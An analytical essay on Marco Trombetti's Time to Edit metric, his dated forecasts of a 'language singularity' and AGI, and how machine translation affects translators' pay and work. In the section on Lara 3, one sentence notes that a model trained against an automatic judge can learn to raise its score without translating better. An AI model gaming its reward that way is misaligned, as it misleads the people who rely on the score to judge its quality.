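# Marco Trombetti on translation, general intelligence and the human role in AI

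## From correcting machines to measuring them, 1999 to 2022

Marco Trombetti is an Italian computer scientist and entrepreneur who runs Translated, a translation company in Rome. He founded it in 1999 with his wife, Isabelle Andrieu, a linguist. In *The approaching singularity*, an interview in MultiLingual, he calls it one of the first purely internet-based translation services. The company sells human translation to businesses such as Airbnb. It also helped create Matecat, an editing program for professional translators, and owns ModernMT, a machine translation system. Trombetti told Slator (2022), a language industry news outlet, that he had started an investment fund, Pi Campus, with 5 million taken from Translated, and that the fund had made 60 investments. In 2022 he presented a decade of data on translators' working speed as a measure of how fast AI is approaching human ability in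 language and, by further inference, in general.

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text or speech by software. The oldest systems applied rules written by hand. Statistical systems learned word and phrase correspondences from large collections of existing translations, and neural systems, which took over in the later 2010s, use a network trained to produce whole sentences. Where quality matters, a professional usually corrects the output before publication, a step called post-editing. Trombetti says Translated began post-editing in 2002, in an EU-sponsored project with a rule-based system.

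Post-editing tends to save time, though the gain varies by language pair. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, examined 90 million words of work at another company, TranslateMedia, and found post-editing 66% faster on average than translating from scratch. It was 130% faster for French to English but 7% slower for English to Swedish.

An ordinary MT engine repeats a mistake until its developers retrain it, which can take months. Adaptive MT changes its suggestions at once in response to a translator's corrections, without retraining. Matecat grew out of a European research project on this problem, in which Translated worked with the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento and the universities of Edinburgh and Maine from 2011 to 2014. *The MateCat Tool* (Federico, Bertoldi and colleagues, 2014), which Trombetti co-wrote, describes how it works. Each time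 a translator finishes a segment (usually a sentence), the program sends the corrected version to the MT server, which adapts to that user immediately. The program also records how long the segment stayed open, and Trombetti later used these timings to judge MT.

### Symbiosis, and the Airbnb case

Trombetti calls this arrangement human-machine symbiosis. He traces it to a question, quoted in Refactoring's *Combining AI and Human Work*, about how AI could help professional translators be faster. The machine suggests a translation, the professional corrects it, and the correction feeds back into the model, so the next suggestion in the same document is a little better. Over months, the corrections also add up to a body of high-quality text in the customer's vocabulary. Translated lets other translators use Matecat for free and receives their corrections in return, which extends the loop beyond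 its own jobs. By late 2022, Trombetti considered the loop necessary because he believed text from the web could no longer improve MT.

His main example is Airbnb. By his account to Slator, Airbnb moved all its translation to Translated in the first year. Professional translators worked as usual while ModernMT made suggestions and learned as they went, and Airbnb paid nothing extra for the training. By the end of that year, the resulting model beat Google Translate nine times out of ten. Airbnb then made machine translation the default across its site, covering 700 million reviews and 7 million listings in 62 languages, plus chats between users and customer support. Visitors see the translation first and can click to see the original. People now translate about 1% of the content.

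These are a supplier's figures about a customer, and Trombetti did not say how anyone ran the comparison with Google. A model trained for a year on Airbnb's text ought to beat a general-purpose engine on that text, so the result is better evidence for customisation than for any claim about MT in general. Trombetti's estimate in the interview that the machine replaced 300 man-years of human labour is surely wrong. At 500 words an hour, his own round figure for a translator, 300 working years would produce under 300 million words, less than one word per review. The real figure must be far higher, which strengthens his point that nobody would have paid people to do this.

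### Time to Edit

In 2011, Translated settled on Time to Edit (TTE) as its measure of whether the loop was working. TTE is the number of seconds a professional spends checking and correcting a machine translation, divided by the number of words in the source. If a ten-word sentence takes twenty seconds, its TTE is 2.

The usual alternatives compare strings of text. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn the machine's output into the final version. BLEU, for two decades the standard score in MT research, measures how many words and short phrases the output shares with a reference translation prepared beforehand. Trombetti complains that these scores worked while MT was bad but became less able to distinguish between translations as it got good. A translator may puzzle over a sentence for half a minute and then change one character, which edit distance scores as nearly perfect. If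 two translations need no changes but one is fluent and the other awkward, the awkward one takes longer to approve, and only measuring time captures the difference. Time also matters commercially, because customers pay by the word and a translation company therefore wants to cut the time spent on the work.

In *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort* (2012), Koponen, Aziz and colleagues proposed the same idea as Translated, on similar grounds. Later independent work mostly supports Trombetti's case against edit distance. Terribile found only a moderate correlation between post-editing speed and the number of changes to the machine's output, and a weak one when the count included text retrieved from earlier translations.

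The history of BLEU also partly fits his account. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, found that each extra BLEU point saved 0.16 seconds per word with older statistical engines. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, studied the same question with neural engines and found a less clear relation. Fifteen professionals post-edited English–Czech output from 13 systems, mixed with human translations and untranslated text. Higher BLEU scores went with very slightly longer editing times across all the engines, but with shorter times among the best eight.

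If BLEU no longer predicts editing time, BLEU may be a poor measure of quality, editing time may be a noisy one, or both. In the Czech data, output from the engine with the lowest BLEU score took 5.1 seconds per word to edit. Output from one of the highest-scoring engines took 8.0, longer than translating from scratch, yet when reviewers marked the errors left in the post-edited texts, that engine's texts had the lowest average severity. With only fifteen people, differences between them could account for much of this. *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019) similarly concluded that editing time depends heavily on who is editing. Trombetti would answer that averaging over enough people cancels the noise. That works for random noise, but it doesn't correct for slow changes in who is translating or what they translate.

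### The data of 2022

Trombetti presented the results in September 2022 in Orlando, at the conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas (AMTA). He gave the keynote of the track for MT users and providers, according to the proceedings of AMTA (2022). Translated's written account, *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, followed in December. It uses more than 2 billion edits that 136,000 freelancers made in Matecat. Trombetti told Slator that 10,000 of them had produced 90% of the data, so the effective sample of people is smaller.

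This evidence was unusual for MT because it came from professionals working on real jobs, from literature to technical manuals, who saw each sentence in its document. Earlier claims that machines had matched human translators typically rested on a few hundred news sentences, often judged by amateurs.

The machine translation suggestions came from Google's statistical system in 2015 and 2016, then from Google's neural system, and from 2018 increasingly from ModernMT, as translators chose to switch. TTE fell in a nearly straight line, although Translated had expected a sudden drop with each new type of model. The company suggests that the decline was steady because translators adopted the new models gradually.

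The company then narrowed the sample to high-quality completed jobs in six languages with plenty of data: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It kept only sentences for which the translator had no stored translation to reuse. It excluded conversions between variants of one language, such as British to American English, and jobs for large customers, whose specially trained models give much better times than average. It also excluded sentences that the translator left unedited or that took more than 10 seconds per word. The 2 billion edits are the total collected before this filtering, and the company does not say how many remained.

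### What counts as the singularity

Trombetti uses "singularity" in a narrower sense than most writing on AI, where it means the point at which machines surpass human intelligence or progress escapes human control. He calls his version the language singularity and has defined it in more than one way.

| Version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equal checking time | A professional needs no longer to edit a machine translation than to edit another professional's |
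| One second | Average TTE falls to about one second per word, the time it takes to approve a translation that needs no change |
| Internal | Fewer than 5 minor errors per thousand words, delivery in under 500 milliseconds, and less than a thousandth of the cost of human translation |

He told Slator that the company has the internal version to avoid tricking itself. A giant model might already have been very good in 2022, but nobody would have bought it if it cost ten times as much as a translator. Even a machine that met the strictest of these conditions would leave people a good deal to do. Wooten points out in *Human Translation Skills* that a machine that met Trombetti's definition would replace the translator only in the first step of a longer process.

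Trombetti treats the three as versions of one event, but they need not be. Translated reports about 50 errors per thousand words in raw machine output, about 10 after one professional has reviewed it, and 5 after a second. Under the internal definition, the machine must therefore match text that has been reviewed twice. In 2022 its error rate was roughly ten times too high for that, although measured by time it was more than halfway to the goal.

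One second per word is also a doubtful measure of equal checking time, because it is the time needed to approve a perfect sentence, and human translations are not always perfect. Terribile found that revisers of human translations typically checked 1,200 to 3,870 words an hour, or 3.0 to 0.9 seconds per word. Trombetti's target of one second is near the fast end of that range, and the 2 seconds he reported for 2022 is already within it. This suggests that the threshold for equal checking time is above one second, but it does not show that MT had reached parity, because the two companies measured time differently and handled different texts.

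The Czech experiment suggests the same. Post-editors who received an unlabelled, finished human translation still spent 3.2 seconds per word on it. A second group, who expected text that someone had already corrected, spent 5.3 seconds per word on the same translation. Checking a colleague's work may not take a fixed amount of time per word.

### The projection

The arithmetic is simple. TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) gives a TTE of about 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds at the end of 2022. That is a fall of 1.5 seconds in seven years, or 0.21 a year. One second remains, and 1 ÷ 0.21 is about 4.7 years, which leads to the second half of 2027. (The company's head of content preferred 2028, give or take a year.)

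Accounts differ on the starting point. Trombetti has also described a fall from 4 seconds to 2.2, and he told Slator that the figure was 4.55 seconds in 2007. At least the year is probably a mistake, because 2007 is before Matecat existed and before the company adopted the measure. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* starts from 3 seconds in 2017.

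| Figures | Fall per year | Years left to one second |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s in 2015 to 2 s in 2022 (TNW) | 0.21 s | 4.7 |
| 4 s to 2.2 s over seven years | 0.26 s | 4.7 |
| 3 s in 2017 to 2 s in 2022 (MultiLingual) | 0.20 s | 5 |
| 4.55 s in 2007 to 2 s in 2022 (Slator) | 0.17 s | 5.9 |
| 2 s in 2022, at the yearly fall that MultiLingual states | just over 0.1 s | about 9 |

The last row conflicts with its source article, which gives a fall of little more than a tenth of a second a year and still arrives at 2027 or 2028. The article's end points imply twice that rate. Without that row, the date varies by only about a year, even though the starting figures are imprecise.

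The shape of the curve matters more. Suppose one second of TTE is reading time that no engine can remove. Correction time then fell from 2.5 seconds to 1 in seven years, a drop of 60%. If it kept shrinking at that rate, TTE would be about 1.5 seconds in late 2027 and 1.4 at the end of 2029, and would never quite reach 1. A straight line and a flattening curve can look much alike until the last stretch. Translated reports a straight line, and hypothesizes that each step takes exponentially more resources than the one before, but that computing power, data and algorithms improve fast enough to keep up. Trombetti was less sure when he spoke to MultiLingual, and said that things might become more complex near the end and take more years.

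### How far to trust the measure

The oddest choice is to remove unedited sentences, which the company says give no information about TTE. Yet Trombetti's best argument for measuring time was the pair of sentences that need no edit and differ only in how long they take to approve, and the filter discards both. The filter also creates a mismatch with the target, which is the time for a sentence that needs no change. The average covers only sentences that someone changed, which takes longer than just reading them. As MT improves, the easy sentences drop out of the sample and the hard ones stay. This probably makes progress look slower than it was, which does not flatter the company. But the average could stay above one second even after most of the output had become perfect.

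The 10-second limit is also a judgement call. Some limit is necessary because translators get interrupted. Ten years earlier, *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation* (Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti, 2012) had discarded only times above 30 seconds or below half a second per word. Zouhar and colleagues, who capped thinking time at 10 seconds per word, warn that the choice of filter significantly affects the result. Weaker engines presumably produced more very slow edits, so a tight limit would trim the early years most and make the decline look less steep. It also hides how long the worst failures took to fix in 2022.

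Translated anticipated part of this. It names two things besides MT quality that could move TTE, the editing program and the standard of the translators' work, and calls the influence of both negligible. It says that the time translators take over perfect translations stayed stable, so Matecat's development cannot have mattered much, and that the error rate of delivered work did not change significantly. This is a reasonable defence. The steady times on perfect translations also count against the suspicion that people were simply rushing. The 2012 paper lends some support, since it put the effect of different screen layouts and working habits at about half a second per segment, or 0.05 seconds per word in a ten-word sentence. But the company has not published the yearly figures for either the times on perfect translations or the error rate.

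The reply also doesn't address changes in the mix of work. The 2012 field test found that a segment took about 4 seconds plus 3.6 seconds for every word in it. On that formula, a five-word segment has a TTE of 4.4 seconds per word and a twenty-word segment 3.8, even if the machine's quality is the same. The gap of 0.6 seconds equals about three years of the reported trend. The target language matters as much. In *DivEMT* (2022), an experiment with six target languages, translating from scratch took about twice as long per word into Italian or Ukrainian as into Turkish. TTE would fall if the work on Matecat shifted towards longer sentences, easier language pairs or faster translators, but whether it did is not public.

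Averages can mislead even when the mix is steady. Terribile found that in English-to-Polish work at TranslateMedia, the mean speed of post-editing was 18% higher than that of translating from scratch, although post-editing was on average slower in 89% of the jobs. A small number of very fast jobs had raised the mean.

ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the product's own blog, attributes the gains in the trend line largely to ModernMT's adaptive design and to the way Translated runs its business, and says that public engines could not easily match them. It adds that translators used MT only where it was useful, which tilts the sample towards sentences the machine handles well. If the post is right, the data show a real achievement, but for one well-organised workflow in six favoured languages rather than for MT as a whole, let alone AI. Trombetti told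 TNW that his forecast held for the top ten languages and texts of average complexity, and that singularity might never come for some rare languages.

Published reactions came mostly from people in the translation business, who argued more about parity than about the method. Warner collected several in *The Great Gap*. Konstantin Dranch, co-founder of the MT consultancy Custom.MT, thought machines had already reached human level in a few major languages but were far from it in Turkish. Olga Beregovaya of the translation company Smartling also thought MT was very close to human level, but wanted the industry to rethink what parity means. Christopher Kurz, who manages translation at the German firm ENERCON, was the most sceptical. He wanted machines to meet the standards customers set for people, and in his experience no MT system could yet read a client's style guide and follow it.

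## Translation as a forecast of general intelligence, 2022 to 2026

Editing times are evidence about translation. To turn them into a forecast for AI as a whole, Trombetti relies on an argument about language that he has made in pieces since 2022:

- Language is the most human ability, so it is the hardest for machines.
- Translating well takes a model of reality as well as a knowledge of words.
- Translation has led AI before, because researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation.
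- Errors in translation cannot hide, so progress there is real.
- Once machines translate as well as professionals, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across intellectual tasks in general, will "probably" follow "immediately after".

### What he argues and what he assumes

Trombetti mostly assumes that language is the hardest problem. In 2022, Translated quoted him as saying that machines struggle with it because it is "the most natural thing for humans". The abstract of his 2025 talk, *Translation and the limits of autoregressive transformers*, calls it "the highest expression of human intelligence". But seeing and walking come to people at least as naturally. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match one-year-olds in perception and movement. By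 that reasoning, a household robot would be a better test of general intelligence than a machine translator.

The history of the transformer is accurate, and Trombetti retold it in Translated's *Where AI Began* (2026), in which he traces generative AI to machine translation. That history shows that an advance once spread from translation to the rest of AI, but more recently advances have spread the other way. According to the company's own chronology in *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), the translation industry has worked since 2022 by specialising large language models. Lara, the translation model Translated launched in 2024, is one of these specialised models.

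The claim about errors is the weakest. At the ai-PULSE conference in Paris in December 2025, Trombetti said that nobody notices a small hallucination in a chatbot's answer, but "if you hallucinate in translation, you make everyone laugh", according to Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*. That may be true of menus and slogans, but most people who use a translation cannot read the original, so they have little chance of noticing a fluent mistranslation.

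Even people who know both languages miss many translation errors. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that most translation systems get wrong, each with rules describing the mistake to look for. Twenty-two annotators scored translations of 317 of them. Before reading the rules, they gave human translations 81 out of 100 and those by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 77. After reading the rules, they gave 91 and 68.

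### Bar-Hillel's pen

Translated writes that many AI researchers consider translation the closest thing to AGI, but names none. The idea goes back at least to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and the first full-time researcher in machine translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a child who finds a lost toy box. Readers understand that the pen is a playpen because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply a machine with all such facts, and recommended a partnership between machine and post-editor, much as Trombetti does.

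In the 1980s Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for problems as hard as general intelligence, and translation became a standard example. She modelled the name on "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. Mathematicians can prove that an efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for all the others, but nobody has a comparable proof for translation.

The remaining intuition is that a text can be about anything, so a perfect translator may need to know anything. Sentences like Bar-Hillel's still cause errors. One item in the benchmark reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all used the female one.

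The intuition is not enough to support Trombetti's conclusion about AGI, however. Understanding a text is often much easier than doing what it describes, and a translator can translate a mathematical proof without being able to find one. The intuition also concerns the hardest sentences, whereas Time to Edit is an average over everyday work. Translated excludes the slowest sentences from that average, probably including many of the kind Bar-Hillel had in mind.

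### Five forecasts

Trombetti or his company has given a date for the language singularity at least five times since the start of 2023. The dates appear in his interview with TNW, Translated's *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024), his essay *Evolving Doors*, his ai-PULSE talk and Pulse 2.0's summer 2026 interview, *Translated*. *Evolving Doors* has no publication date, but it mentions OpenAI's o1 model, so he wrote it in late 2024 at the earliest.

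| Source | Forecast | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| TNW, January 2023 | "within this decade, at least for the top 10 languages", for texts of average complexity | MT is better than top human translations |
| Translated, November 2024 | "in 2025", with a new version of Lara | Top professionals spend as long reviewing the AI's work as a colleague's |
| Trombetti, *Evolving Doors* | "a series of events": some languages immediately, some in four years, "others in thirty years or more" | Not defined |
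| Scaleway, 4 December 2025 | The early 2030s | A translation needs no correction |
| Pulse 2.0, summer 2026 | "by 2027 or 2028", for all major language pairs | "AI-assisted translation" matches top translators working alone |

If AGI follows immediately after the singularity, each of these is also a forecast of AGI.

The forecast for 2025 failed. Translated released a second version of Lara in the middle of that year and reported quality gains of up to 46% across 50 languages, yet by December Trombetti had moved the date to the next decade. The company had based the 2025 date on "early evaluation", apparently a count of errors in a test version of the next model. But the company defined the singularity by the time people spend reviewing, which does not necessarily fall when the number of errors does.

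*Evolving Doors* weakens the argument more than a missed date does. Trombetti explains that languages will reach the singularity at different times because they have different amounts of data, and that some will need at least a thousand years to collect as much as English has now. (He hopes that recorded speech could speed this up, which may be how he gets to thirty years.) But if a machine can be as good as a professional in French and useless in another language, translation quality depends heavily on the supply of text. That makes it a poor guide to general intelligence, which should not vary with the language. And if the singularity takes thirty years to complete, it is unclear what "immediately after" means.

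Trombetti's forecast of 2027 or 2028 returns to the 2022 projection. Neither the Pulse 2.0 interview nor the Lara 3 announcement includes new Time to Edit figures to justify it, and he doesn't mention the slowdown in the interview. The obvious reason for his renewed confidence is Lara 3, which the company announced that July as its largest jump in quality between two generations.

The two dates may also describe different events. A translation that needs no correction meets a higher standard than one that is as quick to check as a colleague's. In the interview, Trombetti says the company expects its next model to reach equal checking time. He then presents 2027 or 2028 as what success would look like, which makes it as much a goal as a prediction, and defines that success as "AI-assisted" translation. If a professional is doing the assisted work, this is a low standard, because post-editors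 have been delivering publishable text for years.

### Are 2.4 errors fewer than 5?

Translated's *The Power of Languages* (2024) advertised that Lara made 2.4 errors per thousand words. Trombetti's internal threshold in 2022 had been fewer than 5. If the advertised figure is accurate, Lara had already met that threshold on the day Translated forecast the singularity for the following year.

The figures are not comparable. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* reports testing Lara on chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. Professional reviewers marked errors such as mistranslations, omissions and bad grammar without knowing whether Lara or a person had done the translation. Blind review is sensible, but these texts cover a narrower range than the work behind the 2022 data, and the threshold of 5 applied to minor errors, while the new count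 does not separate minor errors from serious ones. The assessment also plots a "typical" MT system on a scale that ends at 12 errors, whereas in 2022 the company put raw machine output at about 50. Either ordinary MT improved at least fourfold in two years, or the text was much easier or the counting much more lenient.

A second test in the same document suggests the latter. Translated took 300 English sentences from real work in tourism, finance and technology and had Lara and three competitors translate them into nine languages. Three professionals judged each translation blind, which passed if at least two considered it suitable for professional use. Lara passed 65% of the time, while Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o passed between 54% and 58% of the time.

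At 2.4 errors per thousand words, Lara would make one error in roughly 21 sentences of 20 words each, yet reviewers rejected about a third of its sentences. Business text is probably harder than chat, and a reviewer can reject a sentence that contains no outright error. But somebody then has to change the sentence, and Time to Edit measures that work. The low error count was therefore a bad basis for predicting equal checking times in 2025.

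### What outsiders found

On ordinary text, independent evaluations put machines further ahead than Trombetti's measure does. The main evaluation is the yearly comparison at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. For most languages, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it an overall score. The organisers supplied whole documents and chose news, speech and social media texts for their difficulty.

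Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Human translations were in the winning group in only six of 15 pairs, and at least one machine did better in the other nine. The human translators were not necessarily the top professionals in Trombetti's definition, and the best systems also struggled with non-standard input, specialised terminology and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Even so, these results came a month before he told ai-PULSE that the singularity was at least four years away.

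For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every system. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), by Kim, Park and Kim, uses software to rank the entries in 21 language pairs. Human post-edits of machine output had the best average rank, 1.3. Human translations made from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table and behind the best machines. This would support Trombetti's belief in pairing people with machines, but automatic scorers may favour text that began as machine output. Kim and colleagues leave the question to the human evaluation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found machines ahead of the human reference on accuracy, although the ranking of systems changed with the scoring method.

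Lara does much worse on the *Last Translation Benchmark*. On the benchmark's 911 most useful texts, Lara passed about 2%, roughly level with Google Translate, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 42%. The benchmark is a stress test and does not estimate everyday quality. Contributors could submit an example only if all but two of the systems they were shown failed it. Those systems included the two leaders but not Lara, so the selection should have hurt Lara less. The benchmark may have tested an old version of Lara, since Lara 3 was open only to selected partners at the end of July and the collection closed on 1 September. Even so, general-purpose models did far better than a specialist on sentences that depend on knowledge of the world. That fits Trombetti's view that translation needs a model of reality, but not his view that progress in translation leads progress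 in general AI.

### Why he thinks progress slowed

Trombetti told ai-PULSE that translation quality was improving more slowly for the first time since 2010. He blamed the design of the models more than any lack of data or computing power. Most language models are autoregressive transformers, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and choose each token based on everything before it.

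His first complaint is that tokenization is ambiguous. Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, mostly according to which strings are common. A rare word may break into pieces that have no meaning or suggest the wrong one. This seems to be a minor cause of failure, since Zouhar and colleagues attribute only 39 of their 3,456 examples to it.

He also objects that these models cannot reason and decode (produce their output) at the same time. A model produces the beginning of a sentence before it has worked out the end. This limit is partly one of speed and cost, because a model can write out its reasoning first, but doing so is slow. Translated had released a model that does this, Lara Think, a month before the talk, and Trombetti says that human evaluators graded it 40% better than the company's baseline.

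Language models passed 7% of the benchmark's examples on average. In an experiment, they passed 90% when the researchers showed them the rules written by the contributors, but only 13% with rules the models had written themselves. The models could usually produce a good translation once they knew what the problem was, but they failed to notice it on their own, and it isn't obvious that reasoning during decoding would fix that.

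The remaining complaint, that models learn only from past human data, is about training, not the transformer. A model that writes one token at a time can also learn by trial and error.

The way editing time is measured could also explain the slowdown. Translators need some minimum time to read each sentence, and unedited sentences are filtered out, so the curve would flatten even if the models kept improving at the same rate. Neither Scaleway's report nor the company's own summary, *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025), gives the figures that would settle the question, such as the time translators spend on sentences they leave unchanged.

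### DVPS and learning by doing

His long-term remedy is DVPS, a five-year, €29 million EU research project that Translated leads with 20 institutions. The project is meant to produce an open foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. The model would handle tokenization differently and follow several lines of reasoning in parallel, using the network's internal numerical states instead of written words. It would also keep learning while people use it.

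DVPS also adds images, sound and sensor data to text. Trombetti told Pulse 2.0 that this should help in noisy rooms with several speakers, with gesture and intonation, and in languages with little written material. Models do have trouble with speech. Transcribed speech was the hardest kind of text at WMT25, probably because of transcription errors, and one item in the *Last Translation Benchmark* is a sarcastic German remark that some models translate as sincere praise.

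MultiLingual's *Translated Announces the 2026 Imminent Research Report* describes Trombetti's wider idea that models will move from learning from archived text to learning through contact with the world, which he calls "Experience in AI." David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, made a similar case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025).

Lara 3, announced on 30 July 2026, applies a modest version of it. The model first learns from human translations in the usual way. In a final phase, it produces several translations of a sentence, an automatic judge scores them down to individual words, and training reinforces what scored well. This cycle repeats millions of times before customers use the model. Translated calls this "learning by doing" and says it overcomes a limit of imitation, since a sentence can be translated well in many ways and copying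 teaches only one.

The model can improve on its examples in this way, but only where the judge scores the better translation higher. The company built the judge from the expertise of professional reviewers, so the model's experience is practice for a simulated reviewer, still based on past human data. A model can also learn to raise its score without translating better. The WMT25 results are a reason for caution, because the system that automatic scores placed first in all but one language pair did considerably worse when people judged it.

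Translated reports that Lara 3 came first in blind human evaluations on the public WMT2025 texts (books, news and user conversations), just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and well ahead of Google and DeepL. On the company's own benchmark of business text, it says Lara 3 led in travel, technology and finance and in all 21 language pairs. It also says Lara 3 is more than 23 times as fast as Fable 5 and translates almost four times as much text for the same money.

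These results are all Translated's own. The announcement gives rankings but not the number of raters or the margins between systems, and Translated chose the business texts on which its lead is widest. Customers can more easily check the claims about speed and cost, and a specialised model could well be much faster and cheaper.

### Mathematics came first

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language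 and its mathematical library, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). That summer Trombetti had described professional-level translation as close but not yet reached.

The proof counts against translation as an early indicator of general intelligence. In December 2025, less than a year before the proof, someone relying on Trombetti's curve would have concluded that AI was reaching the limits of its architecture. But one proof does not amount to AGI, and it doesn't refute the claim that language is the hardest problem, since the hardest problem should be solved last.

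His best reply is probably that translation did come first and that Time to Edit reflected this late. At WMT25, a year before the proof, machines were already ahead of the human reference in nine of 15 language pairs. This reply would preserve the idea that translation leads, but it would undermine Time to Edit, the measure on which he based his dates.

Trombetti could keep his measure and point out that a computer can check a proof, which lets a system try again until it succeeds, whereas no program can certify a translation. Lara 3's judge is an attempt to fill that gap. The difference in checking is a good explanation of why AI succeeded at mathematics first. But it implies that AI acquires abilities in order of how easily a machine can check its own work, which would put translation among the last. AGI could then come before the language singularity, and Trombetti's curve would not predict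 it.

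## What AI does to translators, work and wealth, 2022 to 2026

Trombetti expects the language singularity to bring translators more work. When Translated published its editing-time data in 2022, it estimated that requests for professional translation would "soon" grow at least tenfold and demand for MT at least a hundredfold. It also said it paid freelancers for the words the machine had processed as well as those they translated themselves, which had raised their pay by 25% on average. Trombetti told MultiLingual that translators would move towards cultural mediation, which means handling emotions and cultural differences that correct language alone does not resolve, and that he expected ten times as much work for cultural mediators.

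The company gave no date for "soon". Its announcement also cites an estimate from the market research firm Nimdzi Insights that the number of translated words grows by 6.2% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 38 years. The forecast about demand therefore required growth to accelerate sharply, whereas the forecast about machines extended an existing trend.

### Pay by the word and by the hour

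Trombetti explained the pay rise to Slator with an example in which MT halves the time a translator needs, the company cuts the price per word by 25%, and the translator earns 25% more per hour. The last figure should be 50%. A translator who does 500 words an hour at 10 cents a word makes $50. With MT, the same person does 1,000 words at 7.5 cents and makes $75. A rise of 25% would be right if MT saved 40% of the time. Terribile's average speed-up of 66% equals a time saving of about 40%, so the mistake may be in Trombetti's figure for time saved.

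To earn as much as before, the translator needs to translate a third more words, though this larger workload takes a third less time than the old one. If the agency has no extra work to offer, the translator's income falls by a quarter despite the better hourly rate.

The hourly rate rises only if the price falls by a smaller percentage than the time the work takes. Translators quoted in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) describe much harsher terms. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in that field had cut their rates per word by about half.

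| Terms | Price cut | Speed needed to keep hourly pay | Hourly pay at Terribile's average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trombetti's example | 25% | 1.3 times | up 25% |
| Legal, financial and academic texts | about 50% | 2 times | down 17% |
| Television subtitles | 70% | 3.3 times | down 50% |

The last column is rough, since Terribile's average comes from other texts at another company. But even if MT halved the time, as Trombetti supposes, the subtitler would earn 40% less per hour. Translated may well pay better than these agencies, because Trombetti says sharing the benefit attracts the best translators, but neither the 2022 announcement nor the interview includes its rates.

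Some translators also object to the work itself. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that checking a machine's text against the original is "two or three times harder" than translating, for half the pay. If Rawson is right, Time to Edit misses part of the effort, because looking for errors may be more tiring per second than writing. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) notes that translators are reported to dislike post-editing, and that some platforms impose it on them at low rates.

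### The testimony of 2023

On 22 November 2023 Trombetti (2023) testified to the labour committee of the Italian Chamber of Deputies for its inquiry into AI and jobs. He began by saying that he had worked hard for years so that AI would replace him, his staff and his translators. He meant that it should take over the drudgery, but he did not want to lose the income from work or the dignity of being useful to other people.

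He told the deputies that his translators and employees had become richer on average, but that the gains were very uneven. Some earned three times as much as before and others half. He did not say how many were in each group. If everyone started with the same income and then either tripled or halved it, the average would rise even if just under four in five were earning half as much as before.

*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes a similar split in the market, where the cheap end is under threat, high-quality translators are still in demand at the premium end, and employment in technology-related language jobs is healthy.

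Trombetti's explanation was that translators who use AI were replacing those who do not. The evidence on this is mixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that compared Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to generative AI with those in less affected ones. High-quality workers in the exposed occupations also lost out, though the effect was not always statistically significant. The Financial Times found that many experienced translators refuse post-editing work, and that less skilled people step in as they leave. This fits Trombetti's explanation, but it also means that worse translators are replacing better ones.

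He then predicted that by the end of the decade, almost none of his translators would be able to improve on the machine's output in the main languages. "This scares us," he said (in Italian), because it would force them to adapt quickly. He also conceded Moravec's point, telling the deputies that building brains had proved easier than building arms.

### Latent demand

Trombetti proposed judging which occupations will grow by their latent demand, the demand that appears only when a service becomes cheaper, faster or easier to get. He said AI could create jobs where there is a lot of latent demand, but employment could shrink where there is little.

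The test is sensible, but it needs another condition. Translators' total hours of work equal the number of words people review multiplied by the time each word takes, so employment grows only if the number of words reviewed rises faster than the time per word falls. Higher demand for translation does not guarantee this, because machines can meet it without human review.

Trombetti told Slator in 2022 that productivity could double in about five years. To keep hours level, the reviewed volume would also have to double, which means growing 15% a year. If professional work grew tenfold, hours would increase fivefold. At 6.2% a year, the rate Translated cited and the only one of these with a source, volume would grow by 35% and hours would fall by about a third.

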